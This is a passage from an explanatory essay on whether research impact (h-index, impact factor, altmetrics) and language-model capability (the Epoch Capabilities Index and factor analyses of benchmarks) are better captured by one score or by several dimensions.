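Hirsch's evidence that h identifies accomplished people was weaker. Of the physicists who had won Nobel prizes in the previous 20 years and whose names he could match to a single person, 84% had an h of at least 30. This suggests that prizes usually go to people with a substantial body of work. But it doesn't show how well h distinguishes winners from other physicists, which would require knowing how many of the others also reach 30. Hirsch accepted that a low h can be unfair to the author of a few seminal papers,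 and that a high h can overstate the achievements of someone whose papers have many co-authors.

A better test is whether h predicts what a researcher will do next. Hirsch later reported that h predicted future achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or number of papers. *How relevant is the predictive power of the h-index* (2013) disputes the value of this result. It found that increases in h often depend for a long time on citations to rather old papers. Because h can never fall and may keep rising after a researcher stops publishing, predicting future h partly means predicting citations to existing work.

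Other researchers proposed many variants of the h-index, such as the g-index. If a variant correlates strongly with h, there is little reason to report both. In *A multilevel meta-analysis of studies reporting correlations*, Bornmann, Mutz and colleagues (2011) collected 135 correlations between h and 37 of its variants from 32 studies. The average correlation was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the statistical model, so most variants add little to h. However, one would expect the variants to agree with h because they use the same lists of papers and citations. The result therefore doesn't show whether h also agrees with measures that use other data, such as the online usage data that Bollen and colleagues studied.

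### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, makes a similar case for language models. It calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and maths were largely separate abilities, the median for pairs in different categories should have been much lower. However, some pairs had as few as five models in common, and Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models' release dates are far apart.

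Because of this agreement, Epoch places all models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average wouldn't work, because models have been tested on different benchmarks and averaging would favour those tested only on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No single benchmark can cover the whole range of ability either. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much better.

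The index uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item, the model's capability (its ECI) in place of ability, and the benchmark's slope in place of discrimination. As before, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its own difficulty, but models well below or above that difficulty all score close to 0% or 100%.

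The formula can link models that have no test in common. Suppose an older model takes only an easy benchmark, a newer one takes only a hard benchmark, and each scores 50%. A third model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The two benchmarks are therefore 20 points apart, and so are the older and newer models.

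With real data, Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at the same time. Its current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information. The position and units of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch makes no assumptions about how capability depends on release date or computing power.

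There were 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI published the component analysis described below. Its *Overview* now gives 41, and its page about one model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp (Mar 2025)*, gives "over 43".

### How well the index predicts

The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index assumes a single dimension and can't confirm that there is one. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is "of course not the case", but they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether a single scale would still be informative.

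One way to judge that is to check how well the index reproduces the scores used to build it. Its predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Among the largest errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic, which makes Claude, optimises its models more for coding, while Google DeepMind optimises more for images.

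The index's correlations with its own benchmarks have a median of 0.90 and range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are less informative than they look because, as Epoch AI points out, strong correlations are expected when the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

A more demanding test used the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had one, and checked its predictions on the rest. The R², which measures how much of the variance a prediction accounts for (1 is perfect), was 0.85. When they used individual benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data.

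Six of those benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did. Coverage is part of the argument for a composite, since a benchmark can't be used to predict anything about models that weren't tested on it. Still, newer models are better at almost everything, so some of the agreement between the index and time horizons may only reflect release dates.

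The index can also measure progress over several years. On the paper's original scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Individual benchmarks are hard to use for this comparison because they often stop distinguishing between the best models within months.

Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have, for example, a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155. The general score may be enough for comparing overall capability, but someone choosing a model for mathematics would want the maths score.

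### Epoch's component analysis

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reanalysed the benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a single dimension. Epoch kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model could run with different amounts of reasoning before answering, Epoch used its highest score.

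Principal component analysis requires a complete table, so Epoch filled in the missing scores. It first converted each score s, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then used k-nearest-neighbours imputation, which fills each gap with the average score of the five models with the most similar results, giving the closest models more weight.

The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, as expected when benchmarks correlate positively. The weights Epoch lists range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a parallel analysis, which compares each component with its counterpart in random data, the first was clearly larger, the second was borderline, and the rest were small enough to be noise.

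The second component has positive weights on tests where a model operates a computer or carries out a long task, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on VideoMME, which tests video understanding (−0.35), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude's, and Epoch nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

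Chance would be unlikely to sort models by developer so neatly, which suggests that the second component is real even though it barely passes the test against random data. The errors that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench also fit the pattern. But both analyses use the same Epoch collection of scores, and the five Claude models are closely related, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem. A defender of the single score can accept a small second component, as Epoch does when it calls general capability plus noise a pretty good approximation.

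The imputation is a greater concern because a score averaged from similar models cannot show that a model is unusually good or bad at something. Filling gaps this way probably makes the table look more one-dimensional than complete results would. Epoch also leaves open whether the large first component reflects one underlying ability or developers working on every skill at once.

### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

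Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) obtained a stronger result with factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which range from science questions and competition maths to coding, long documents and conversations in which the model has to use tools. They used principal axis factoring, which analyses only the variance that the metrics share.

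Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. This share is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, 89% for GPQA Diamond, and 75% on average across the ten benchmarks.

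The paper is mainly about NeuroCognition, a new benchmark made from three psychological tests, and it treats the single factor as a sign that existing benchmarks are redundant. NeuroCognition's own results give some support to a single score, because its average correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks across ten models. But the standard average correlated at only 0.09 with scores on the picture version of NeuroCognition's Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one infers the missing figure in a grid. With ten models, both correlations are very uncertain.

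An earlier study shows why finding a single factor in parallel analysis doesn't settle whether one score is enough. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used results that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had published by March 2024 for 3,862 models. Removing near-duplicates left 591. They assembled 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge from the available benchmarks. All correlations between the tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

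Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors beneath a general one, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a fit index similar to the CFI, was 0.81, and they wanted at least 0.95. They chose a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading, and let the residuals correlate within three pairs of similar tests. This model fitted well on the CFI (0.98) and SRMR (0.03), but less well on the RMSEA (0.09).

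In the final model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the 12 tests, and omega-hierarchical was 0.94. The total score therefore measures the general factor very well, even though a third of the variance in the individual tests has other sources. This is good evidence for using a composite to rank models. It is weaker evidence that the tests measure only one dimension, since the researchers had to add a group factor and three extra correlations to make the model fit. They had also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the other questions in the same test, which would tend to make each test more uniform.

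*metabench* looked for redundancy among individual questions. Using results from more than 5,000 language models, it selected the most informative questions from six benchmarks and kept less than 3% of the original 28,632. From the answers to these, it could estimate a model's score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and the total score with an error of 0.58 points. If the six errors were independent and of equal size, averaging would reduce them to 1.24/√6 = 0.51 points. The actual error is close to that, so most of the noise in the six estimates cancels out in the total.

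*metabench* estimates a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. These estimates have a single common factor whose rank correlation with the total score is 0.94, which supports using one number to rank the models. Because *metabench* estimates the six abilities separately, its small errors in estimating accuracy on individual benchmarks show that most of the questions are unnecessary, but they don't show that one number could replace all six scores.

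### Why the percentages are not comparable

One dimension captures half of the variance in Epoch's analysis, 66% in Ilić and Gignac's and 75% in Haznitrama and colleagues'. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the general factor is stronger in one study than in another.

| Analysis | Models | Metrics | What the percentage describes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later, with gaps filled | First principal component | About 50% |
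| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Single common factor | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor in a bifactor model | 66% |

The choice of method can change the result considerably. For the four invented benchmarks in the previous section, the same correlations gave a share of 75% for the first principal component, 67% for the best single factor and 60% for the general factor of the bifactor model.

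The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's data have a mean correlation of 0.73, so an equally weighted sum of them captures (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 = 75% of their variance. The first principal component captures at least as much, because its weights maximise the variance captured. If Ilić and Gignac had reported that component, their figure would have been at least 75%, instead of the 66% they reported for a bifactor model's general factor. The gap between their result and that of Haznitrama and colleagues is therefore not evidence that the general factor became stronger between 2024 and 2026.

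The first component's share of the variance also depends on which metrics are included. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests, covering ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Near-duplicates like these tend to increase the first component's share without adding information. A narrow set of tests can also increase it, and Ilić and Gignac suggest that their percentage may be somewhat inflated because none of their tests measured spatial ability.

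Random error has the opposite effect. Short tests are noisier, which lowers their correlations even if the abilities behind them are the same. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. The range of models can also affect the percentage, since a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models usually produces higher correlations.

The same problems affect comparisons with people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the language-model tests, compared with a typical 40 to 50% in human mental tests. Ilić and Gignac think part of this gap arises because the language-model tests were more reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97, compared with the 0.88 or less they give for a standard human intelligence test. Reliability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the six shorter tests correlated more strongly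 than human tests usually do.

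## The case from citation data that impact has several dimensions

According to *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026), institutions increasingly use the impact factor and the h-index to assess researchers and allocate funds. Most of the well-known complaints about these scores concern their formulas, and a better formula might resolve them. A deeper objection is that impact has several dimensions, and the evidence for that has to come from how different metrics vary together.

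### Faults in the impact factor

The impact factor is a mean, so a few highly cited papers can dominate it. Suppose a journal publishes ten articles with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 35 citations. The mean is 5, but eight of the ten articles have fewer than 5 citations and the median is 1.5. Without the most cited article, the mean would fall to 1.7.

Journals can rank differently by median citations than by impact factor. *Altmetric attention and citation performance in sport science* lists 30 leading journals in that field. The three with the highest impact factors are the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* (16.2), the *Journal of Sport and Health Science* (10.3) and *Sports Medicine* (9.4). Their median citations per paper are 25, 28 and 30, which is the opposite order. Skewed citation counts could explain the reversal, but so could differences in the papers and years used for the two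 measures. Citations also vary widely within each journal. In the *Journal of Sport and Health Science*, the middle half of the papers spans about 43 citations.

Bollen and colleagues note that people use a journal's impact factor to judge its articles, and then the authors, their departments, their universities and even whole countries. *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?* (2017) shows that the first step, from journal to article, is weak. It analysed metrics for 33,683 papers and found that the impact factor of a paper's journal had a loading of 0.92 on a factor of its own and only 0.31 on the factor for the paper's readers and citations.

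Fields also differ in how many recent papers they cite. Suppose a field publishes N papers a year that cite only papers in the field, and each cites r papers from the previous two years. Each year's papers then make rN citations to the 2N papers from the previous two years, so the field's average impact factor is r/2. The average is 4 if each paper cites eight recent papers and 1 if each cites two. Biomedical papers tend to cite many recent papers and mathematics papers tend to cite few, so a mathematics journal can lead its field with an impact factor that would be low in biomedicine.

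To calculate the impact factor, Clarivate counts citations to everything in a journal but divides only by the number of its articles and reviews. If a journal's 100 articles have 300 citations and its letters and editorials have 60, its impact factor is 360/100 = 3.6, although its articles average only 3.0 citations. Relabelling 20 of the articles as letters would raise the figure to 360/80 = 4.5 without any extra citations.

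Each of these faults can be fixed without giving up a single number. A publisher could report the median, divide by the field's average, or count the same items in the numerator and denominator. So these faults don't show that impact has more than one dimension.

### Inconsistent rankings from the h-index

The h-index has a different problem, which is that it can reverse the ranking of two researchers after both make the same improvement. Researcher A has five papers with 5 citations each, so h = 5. Researcher B has four papers with 10 citations each, so h = 4. Both then publish four more papers that receive 10 citations each. A now has nine papers, but only four have more than 5 citations, so A's h stays at 5. B now has eight papers with 10 citations each, so B's h rises to 8.

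Waltman and van Eck (2011) argue in *The inconsistency of the h-index* that a measure of overall impact shouldn't behave like this. The reversal happens because h ignores each paper's citations above the value of h. B's first four papers had 10 citations each, but h = 4 required only 4 each. The extra citations counted only once B had more papers.

In their other examples, the h-index breaks two similar rules. One is that researchers who improve in the same proportion should keep their order. A researcher with nine papers cited 12 times each and three cited 4 times each has h = 9. A colleague with seven papers cited 15 times each and three cited 5 times each has h = 7. If both publish twice as many papers with the same citation counts, the first researcher's score rises to 12 and the colleague's to 14. The other rule is that a group of higher-ranked researchers should outrank a group of lower-ranked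 ones. Two researchers who each have seven papers cited 9 times each have h = 7, and two who each have six papers cited 10 times each have h = 6. When each pair's papers are pooled, the first pair scores 9 and the second pair 10.

Waltman and van Eck also reject Hirsch's claim that h avoids an arbitrary threshold. The rule compares a number of papers with a number of citations, but nothing makes one paper equivalent to one citation. It could just as well have required h papers with at least 2h citations each, or at least h/2. Under the 2h rule, A would have started with a score of 2 and B with 4, so B would have led from the beginning.

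This argument rules out the ranking claim for h, but not single scores in general. Any score that gives each paper a fixed value based on its citations and adds up the values passes all three tests. Total citations is one such score. Another is the number of papers above a fixed citation threshold, the alternative Waltman and van Eck discuss most. With a threshold of 10, B leads A by 4 to 0 before the new papers and by 8 to 4 afterwards.

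Someone still has to decide how to weigh more papers against more citations per paper. Several proposals report the missing information separately. *The e-Index, Complementing the h-Index for Excess Citations* takes the square root of the citations that h ignores within the core, the h papers that determine the score. B's original core had 40 citations, 24 more than the 16 required for h = 4, so B's e was √24 ≈ 4.9, while A's was 0. *Beyond cumulative impact* (2026) divides h by the researcher's total number of papers. A researcher with h = 20 would score 50% with 40 papers and 10% with 200.

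*The e-Index* calls h and e independent because neither can be calculated from the other. They could still be strongly correlated across real researchers, in which case reporting both would add little. Factor analysis can test whether they are.

### Productivity and citations per paper

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2008), in *Are there better indices for evaluation purposes than the h index?*, applied factor analysis to the h-index and its variants, using data on postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. They found two factors, one for the size of a researcher's core of most cited papers and one for the core's impact. Indices such as h and g loaded on the size factor. (The g-index is the largest number g for which a researcher's g most cited papers have at least g² citations in total.) Indices such as A, the average number of citations per paper in the core, loaded on the factor for impact,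 which better predicted how peers had assessed the researchers.

In a follow-up, *Do We Need the h Index and Its Variants*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2009) asked whether standard measures already covered both factors. When they added each person's number of papers and total citations to the analysis, the number of papers loaded on the same factor as h, and total citations loaded on the same factor as A. If that holds generally, an evaluator could report these two counts and drop the variants. Their meta-analysis found high correlations between h and its variants, which is compatible with there being two factors, since the factors can themselves be strongly correlated.

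The clean split in the 2008 analysis may depend on which researchers it covered. Schreiber, Malesios and Psarakis (2017), in *Categorizing h-index variants*, point out that the 414 researchers averaged only 3.8 papers each, and at least half had an h of 2 or less. These papers averaged 38 citations, so for most of the researchers h was probably limited by the number of papers, not the number of citations. In such a sample h is close to a count of papers, so it would separate from a measure of citations per paper. It would also be hard to predict peers' opinions from the size of the core, because h has so few possible values.

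Schreiber and colleagues tested seven of the same indices on 26 physicists at Chemnitz University of Technology. The group included young researchers and senior professors, who averaged 91 papers each. Two factors again accounted for almost all the variance (97.8%), but most indices loaded on both.

| Index | What it measures | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | Size of the core | 0.84 | 0.52 |
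| h(2) | Papers with at least h(2)² citations each | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| m | Median citations in the core | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| h_w | Core weighted by citations | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| g | Largest g with g² citations in the top g papers | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| R | Square root of the core's total citations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A | Mean citations in the core | 0.54 | 0.84 |

For these physicists, the seven indices come very close to measuring a single dimension. The two factors have similar shares of the variance, 53.6% and 44.2%, because varimax is an orthogonal rotation that tends to spread variance across factors. Without the rotation, the first factor has about 96% of the variance and the second has about 2%, which is too small to matter for most uses. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.84 × 0.54 + 0.52 × 0.84 = 0.89 even between h and A, the two indices that differ most.

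The result changes when the analysis includes measures that don't combine papers and citations. Schreiber and colleagues added the number of papers and the average number of citations across all of a person's papers. The number of papers had loadings of 0.91 and 0.10 on the two factors, and average citations had 0.16 and 0.99. These loadings imply a correlation of only 0.24 between the two measures. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 26 people, but it is far below the 0.89 between h and A. Productivity and citations per paper are therefore much better candidates for separate dimensions than any two variants of h, which correlate with one another partly because each combines productivity and citations per paper.

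Larger studies that Schreiber and colleagues review found similar patterns. Costas and Bordons analysed 348 Spanish natural-resources scientists and found four factors. The h-index loaded on the same factor as the number of papers and total citations, while relative measures, such as the share of a person's papers that were highly cited, made up the other three. They also found that the h-index tends to favour prolific scientists over those who publish a few high-impact papers. Hendrix's study of American medical schools found one component for numbers of papers and citations and another for citations per paper.

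The choice of scale can affect which factor an index belongs to. When Schreiber and colleagues added the number of papers and total citations to their seven indices, h had loadings of 0.82 and 0.55. After they took logarithms of all the data, its loadings were 0.67 and 0.71. Bornmann and colleagues had used logarithms, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Exploratory factor analysis for the Hirsch index, 17 h-type variants* (Schreiber, Malesios and Psarakis, 2012) extended the method to many more indices but again used only 26 physicists, so the sample size remains a problem.

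Schreiber and colleagues recommend reporting h together with A, or g if an evaluator insists on one number. Their loadings for the seven indices give little reason to expect that adding A to h would change many comparisons. The number of papers and average citations would give more distinct information than h and A, although they note that both are harder to obtain because of the long tail of rarely cited papers.

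### Bollen and colleagues' map of journal measures

Bollen and colleagues studied a much wider range of measures, 39 in all, for journals instead of people. They calculated 19 from citation reports from Clarivate's predecessor and 16 from logs of 346 million user interactions on scholarly websites. The other four came from Scimago, which publishes journal rankings based on a separate citation database.

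Many of the measures treat journals as a network. In a citation network, one journal links to another when its articles cite the other's. In a usage network, links are based on how often readers move from one journal to the other within a session. PageRank gives a journal more credit for links from journals that are well connected. Betweenness counts how often a journal lies on the shortest path between two others, so it is high for journals that connect separate fields. Closeness measures how short the paths are from a journal to all the others.

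The researchers ranked the journals on each measure and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. Two measures had no significant correlation with any other, so they dropped them. One was the median age of cited articles, and the other was the usage impact factor, the average use of each article. They applied principal component analysis to the correlations among the remaining 37. The first component captured 66.1% of the variance and the second 17.3%, or 83.4% together. A third raised the total to 92.6%. They then rotated the first two to produce a map, on which the measures have these positions:

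| Measure | Data | First axis | Second axis | Average correlation with the other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact factor | Citations | −1.9 | −5.9 | 0.59 |
| Scimago Journal Rank | Citations | −1.0 | −8.3 | 0.56 |
| Immediacy index (same-year citations per article) | Citations | 1.7 | −7.0 | 0.51 |
| Journal h-index | Citations | −3.3 | −2.0 | 0.68 |
| Total citations | Citations | −4.9 | −1.7 | 0.71 |
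| PageRank (undirected, unweighted) | Citations | −4.9 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| Betweenness (weighted) | Citations | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Betweenness (weighted) | Usage | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.69 |
| Closeness (unweighted) | Usage | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.73 |

The first axis separates usage measures from most citation measures. Bollen and colleagues suggest that it may also separate rapid measures from delayed ones, though they call this interpretation speculative. People can read an article long before they can publish a paper that cites it. The immediacy index fits this idea because it counts only citations from the year of publication and lies on the same side as the usage measures.

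They interpret the second axis as popularity against prestige. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Scientific impact measures compared* (2009) explains that ordinary citation counting treats citations like votes, so it doesn't distinguish popularity from prestige. PageRank and similar measures are designed to distinguish them, and lie above the counting measures on this axis.

Article counts could explain much of the same pattern. Waltman and van Eck distinguish measures that grow with the number of publications from those that take an average per publication. Four of the five lowest measures on the second axis are averages per article, including the impact factor. Total citations, a pure measure of popularity, is much nearer the middle. The Scimago Journal Rank is lowest, even though Scimago designed it to reflect prestige, and its formula divides by the number of articles. The axis may therefore have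 as much to do with journal size as with prestige.

The 83.4% isn't the share of the variation among journals. A loading on a standardised metric can't exceed 1, but the positions on this map reach 8.9 and average zero on both axes. Those figures fit an analysis that treats the table of correlations as the data. In such an analysis, two measures are close together if they correlate similarly with all the others, and the agreement common to every measure is removed before the first component is calculated.

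That agreement is substantial, since the published averages imply that the 37 measures correlate with one another at about 0.70. An equally weighted sum of them would then capture (1 + 36 × 0.70)/37 = 71% of the variance in the journals' ranks, and an ordinary first component would capture at least as much. A defender of the single score could therefore cite the same data. The map shows how the measures differ once one sets aside what they share.

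The impact factor lies at the edge of the map because its ranking of journals correlates less with the other rankings. Bollen and colleagues place it 34th out of 39 by average correlation, although the averages in their table put it 33rd. They suggest usage closeness, which has the highest average correlation, as a better "consensus" measure. But the centre of the map depends on which measures are included. Fifteen of the 37 come from the usage logs and correlate with one another at 0.93 on average, which moves the centre towards them. Including more measures that are averages per article would have put the impact factor closer to the centre.

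The impact factor's correlation with any one measure doesn't depend on which other measures are in the collection, and some of these correlations are low. Its correlation with betweenness in the citation network is only 0.52. A librarian looking for journals that link disciplines would get a poor list by choosing those with high impact factors.

### Readers, tweets and citations

Altmetrics count online attention to individual papers, such as tweets, news stories and saves in the reference manager Mendeley. If impact had one dimension, altmetrics should rise and fall with citations.

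*How well developed are altmetrics?* (2014) analysed four altmetrics together with four citation measures. Two components explained 58% of the variance. The citation measures had loadings between 0.72 and 0.84 on the first component, and Mendeley readers had a loading of 0.68. Twitter and Delicious, a bookmarking site, both had loadings of 0.95 on the second component and almost zero on the first.

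The second component consists of only two metrics, and very low counts could have produced it, so the separation between scholarly and public attention may be less clear than it looks. The papers dated from 2005 to 2011, and *Do altmetrics correlate with citations?* (2014) found that only 15.1% of about 500,000 publications from the second half of 2011 had any altmetric data. A metric that is zero for nearly every paper cannot correlate strongly with citations, even if public and scholarly interest are closely related.

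Altmetrics may not form one dimension either. *Do altmetrics correlate with citations?* found that Twitter, Facebook and Google+ loaded on one component, and news outlets and blogs on another. The first component is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis included the total of all altmetrics alongside the individual metrics that make it up. Still, a total that adds tweets to news stories may combine two kinds of attention.

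In *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?*, a study of 33,683 papers, the first component captured 72% of the variance and the second 13%. The first mainly reflected academic readers and citations, and the second reflected Twitter. The last three of the nine eigenvalues were 0.02 or less, so some of the metrics were near-duplicates, which would have raised the first component's share. In the factor analysis, the Altmetric attention score, a composite of many kinds of online mention, loaded on the same factor as Twitter counts, which mostly determine it. Comparing papers by this score therefore mainly compares their Twitter counts, not their online attention more broadly.

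More recently, *An analysis of the top 500 anesthesiology publications* also found a weak correlation, 0.17, between attention score and citations per year. However, it included only the 500 papers with the highest attention scores, and a narrow range of scores usually lowers a correlation, so the figure for all anaesthesiology papers could be considerably higher.

### Whether the data sources explain the dimensions

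Someone who prefers a single score can reply that these dimensions come from differences between the data sources. Usage logs include activity by students and practitioners who may never publish a paper, while only authors produce citations. Bollen and colleagues' logs also came from a particular set of publishers, databases and universities, including 23 campuses of California State University. All the usage measures share the peculiarities of that sample, which alone would make them correlate more with one another than with citation measures.

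The reply is convincing for the first axis of the map. Bollen and colleagues call the distinction between usage and citation measures "rather superficial". But the reply doesn't explain differences between measures from the same source. The impact factor and citation betweenness both come from the same citation reports and correlate at 0.52, whereas citation betweenness and usage betweenness come from different sources and correlate at 0.75. In this comparison, the calculation matters more than the data source. Different sources also can't explain the separation between a researcher's number of papers and citations per paper, because both come from the same publication records.

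In *How well developed are altmetrics?*, Mendeley reader counts loaded on the same factor as citations, even though they come from a different website and a different group of people from those who write the citing papers. This suggests that the source of the data doesn't determine the factors. In *On the differences between citations and altmetrics*, a study of Finnish articles, Didegah, Bowman and Holmberg (2017) found that much the same characteristics of a paper predicted its Mendeley readers and its citations, which is a likely reason the two loaded together. The journal's impact factor and international collaboration were associated with citations and every altmetric they examined, so the different kinds of attention do have something in common.

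Studies disagree about Mendeley. *Could scientists use Altmetric.com scores to predict longer term citation counts?* (2018) describes an analysis by Buttliere and Buder of 32,862 papers in the journal PLoS ONE. In that analysis, Mendeley reader counts loaded on the same factor as view counts, separate from citations. The analysis included several overlapping counts of views, such as monthly and total views, which would make a factor for views more likely to appear. The papers were also less than two years old, so they had yet to receive many of their citations.

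Differences between populations can also matter to an evaluator. Nurses who use a paper in their work but never publish will appear in usage data but not in citations. A funder concerned only with influence on later research could reasonably leave them out, but one that pays for research to improve nursing would want their use reported separately.

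## The case from language-model benchmarks for several capabilities

Citation counts and usage logs diverge, as expected, because they record different activities. Language-model benchmarks are more alike, since most measure how often a model answers correctly. If their scores still separate into groups, the likely explanation is that models have different strengths, although differences in test format could also contribute. Epoch AI's second component and the group factor that Ilić and Gignac added to their model both support this explanation, but each was small compared with the general factor. Other researchers have argued for between three and eight separate capabilities.

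### Three factors in early models

Kearns describes *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) as the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities. Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. Most of the tasks correlated positively with one another, and the mean correlation was 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance.

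The researchers named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The task of summarising BBC articles loaded at 0.91 on comprehension, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, loaded at 0.96 on reasoning. Four tasks loaded strongly on language modelling, three of which measured how well a model predicts the next piece of an English text.

Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions, gave the clearest reason to keep the factors separate. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). A composite of the two would hide both differences. However, few users would notice the lower language-modelling score, because instruction tuning teaches a model to write useful answers instead of continuing ordinary text.

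The three factors are also compatible with a general factor. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. The product of these correlations is 0.22, which is also the correlation between language modelling and reasoning. A general factor almost identical to comprehension could therefore explain all three correlations. But it would account for only about a quarter of the variance in the reasoning factor (0.51²) and less than a fifth of the variance in the language modelling factor (0.43²).

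These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53, and the analysis had almost as many tasks as models. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected the poor fit from such a small sample. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which put the same four tasks on the language-modelling factor. The grouping is therefore less likely to depend on the method, but it could still be specific to those 29 models.

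Ilić and Gignac later found a much stronger general factor, but none of their tests measured the prediction of ordinary text. Tasks of that kind had separated most clearly in the earlier study, so their absence may partly explain why the two results differ.

### Small components that help with prediction

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models not yet instruction-tuned) on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%.

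The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The sample included models trained specially on code, such as StarCoder, and including them would make programming easier to separate from other abilities. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

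They then modelled each component as a function of the computing power used in training:

S = θ log(C) + ν

Here S is a model's value on a component, C is the computing power, and θ and ν are constants for the model's family (a developer's related models of different sizes). Within each family, this line accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first component. Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same increase in computing power.

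The smaller components were useful for prediction. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming ability was especially important for this. A component's share of the variance in benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular job.

Later researchers questioned the method more than the finding that a few dimensions are enough. Hardy and colleagues object that principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation without specifying which abilities they represent.

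### Eight factors in 44 tasks

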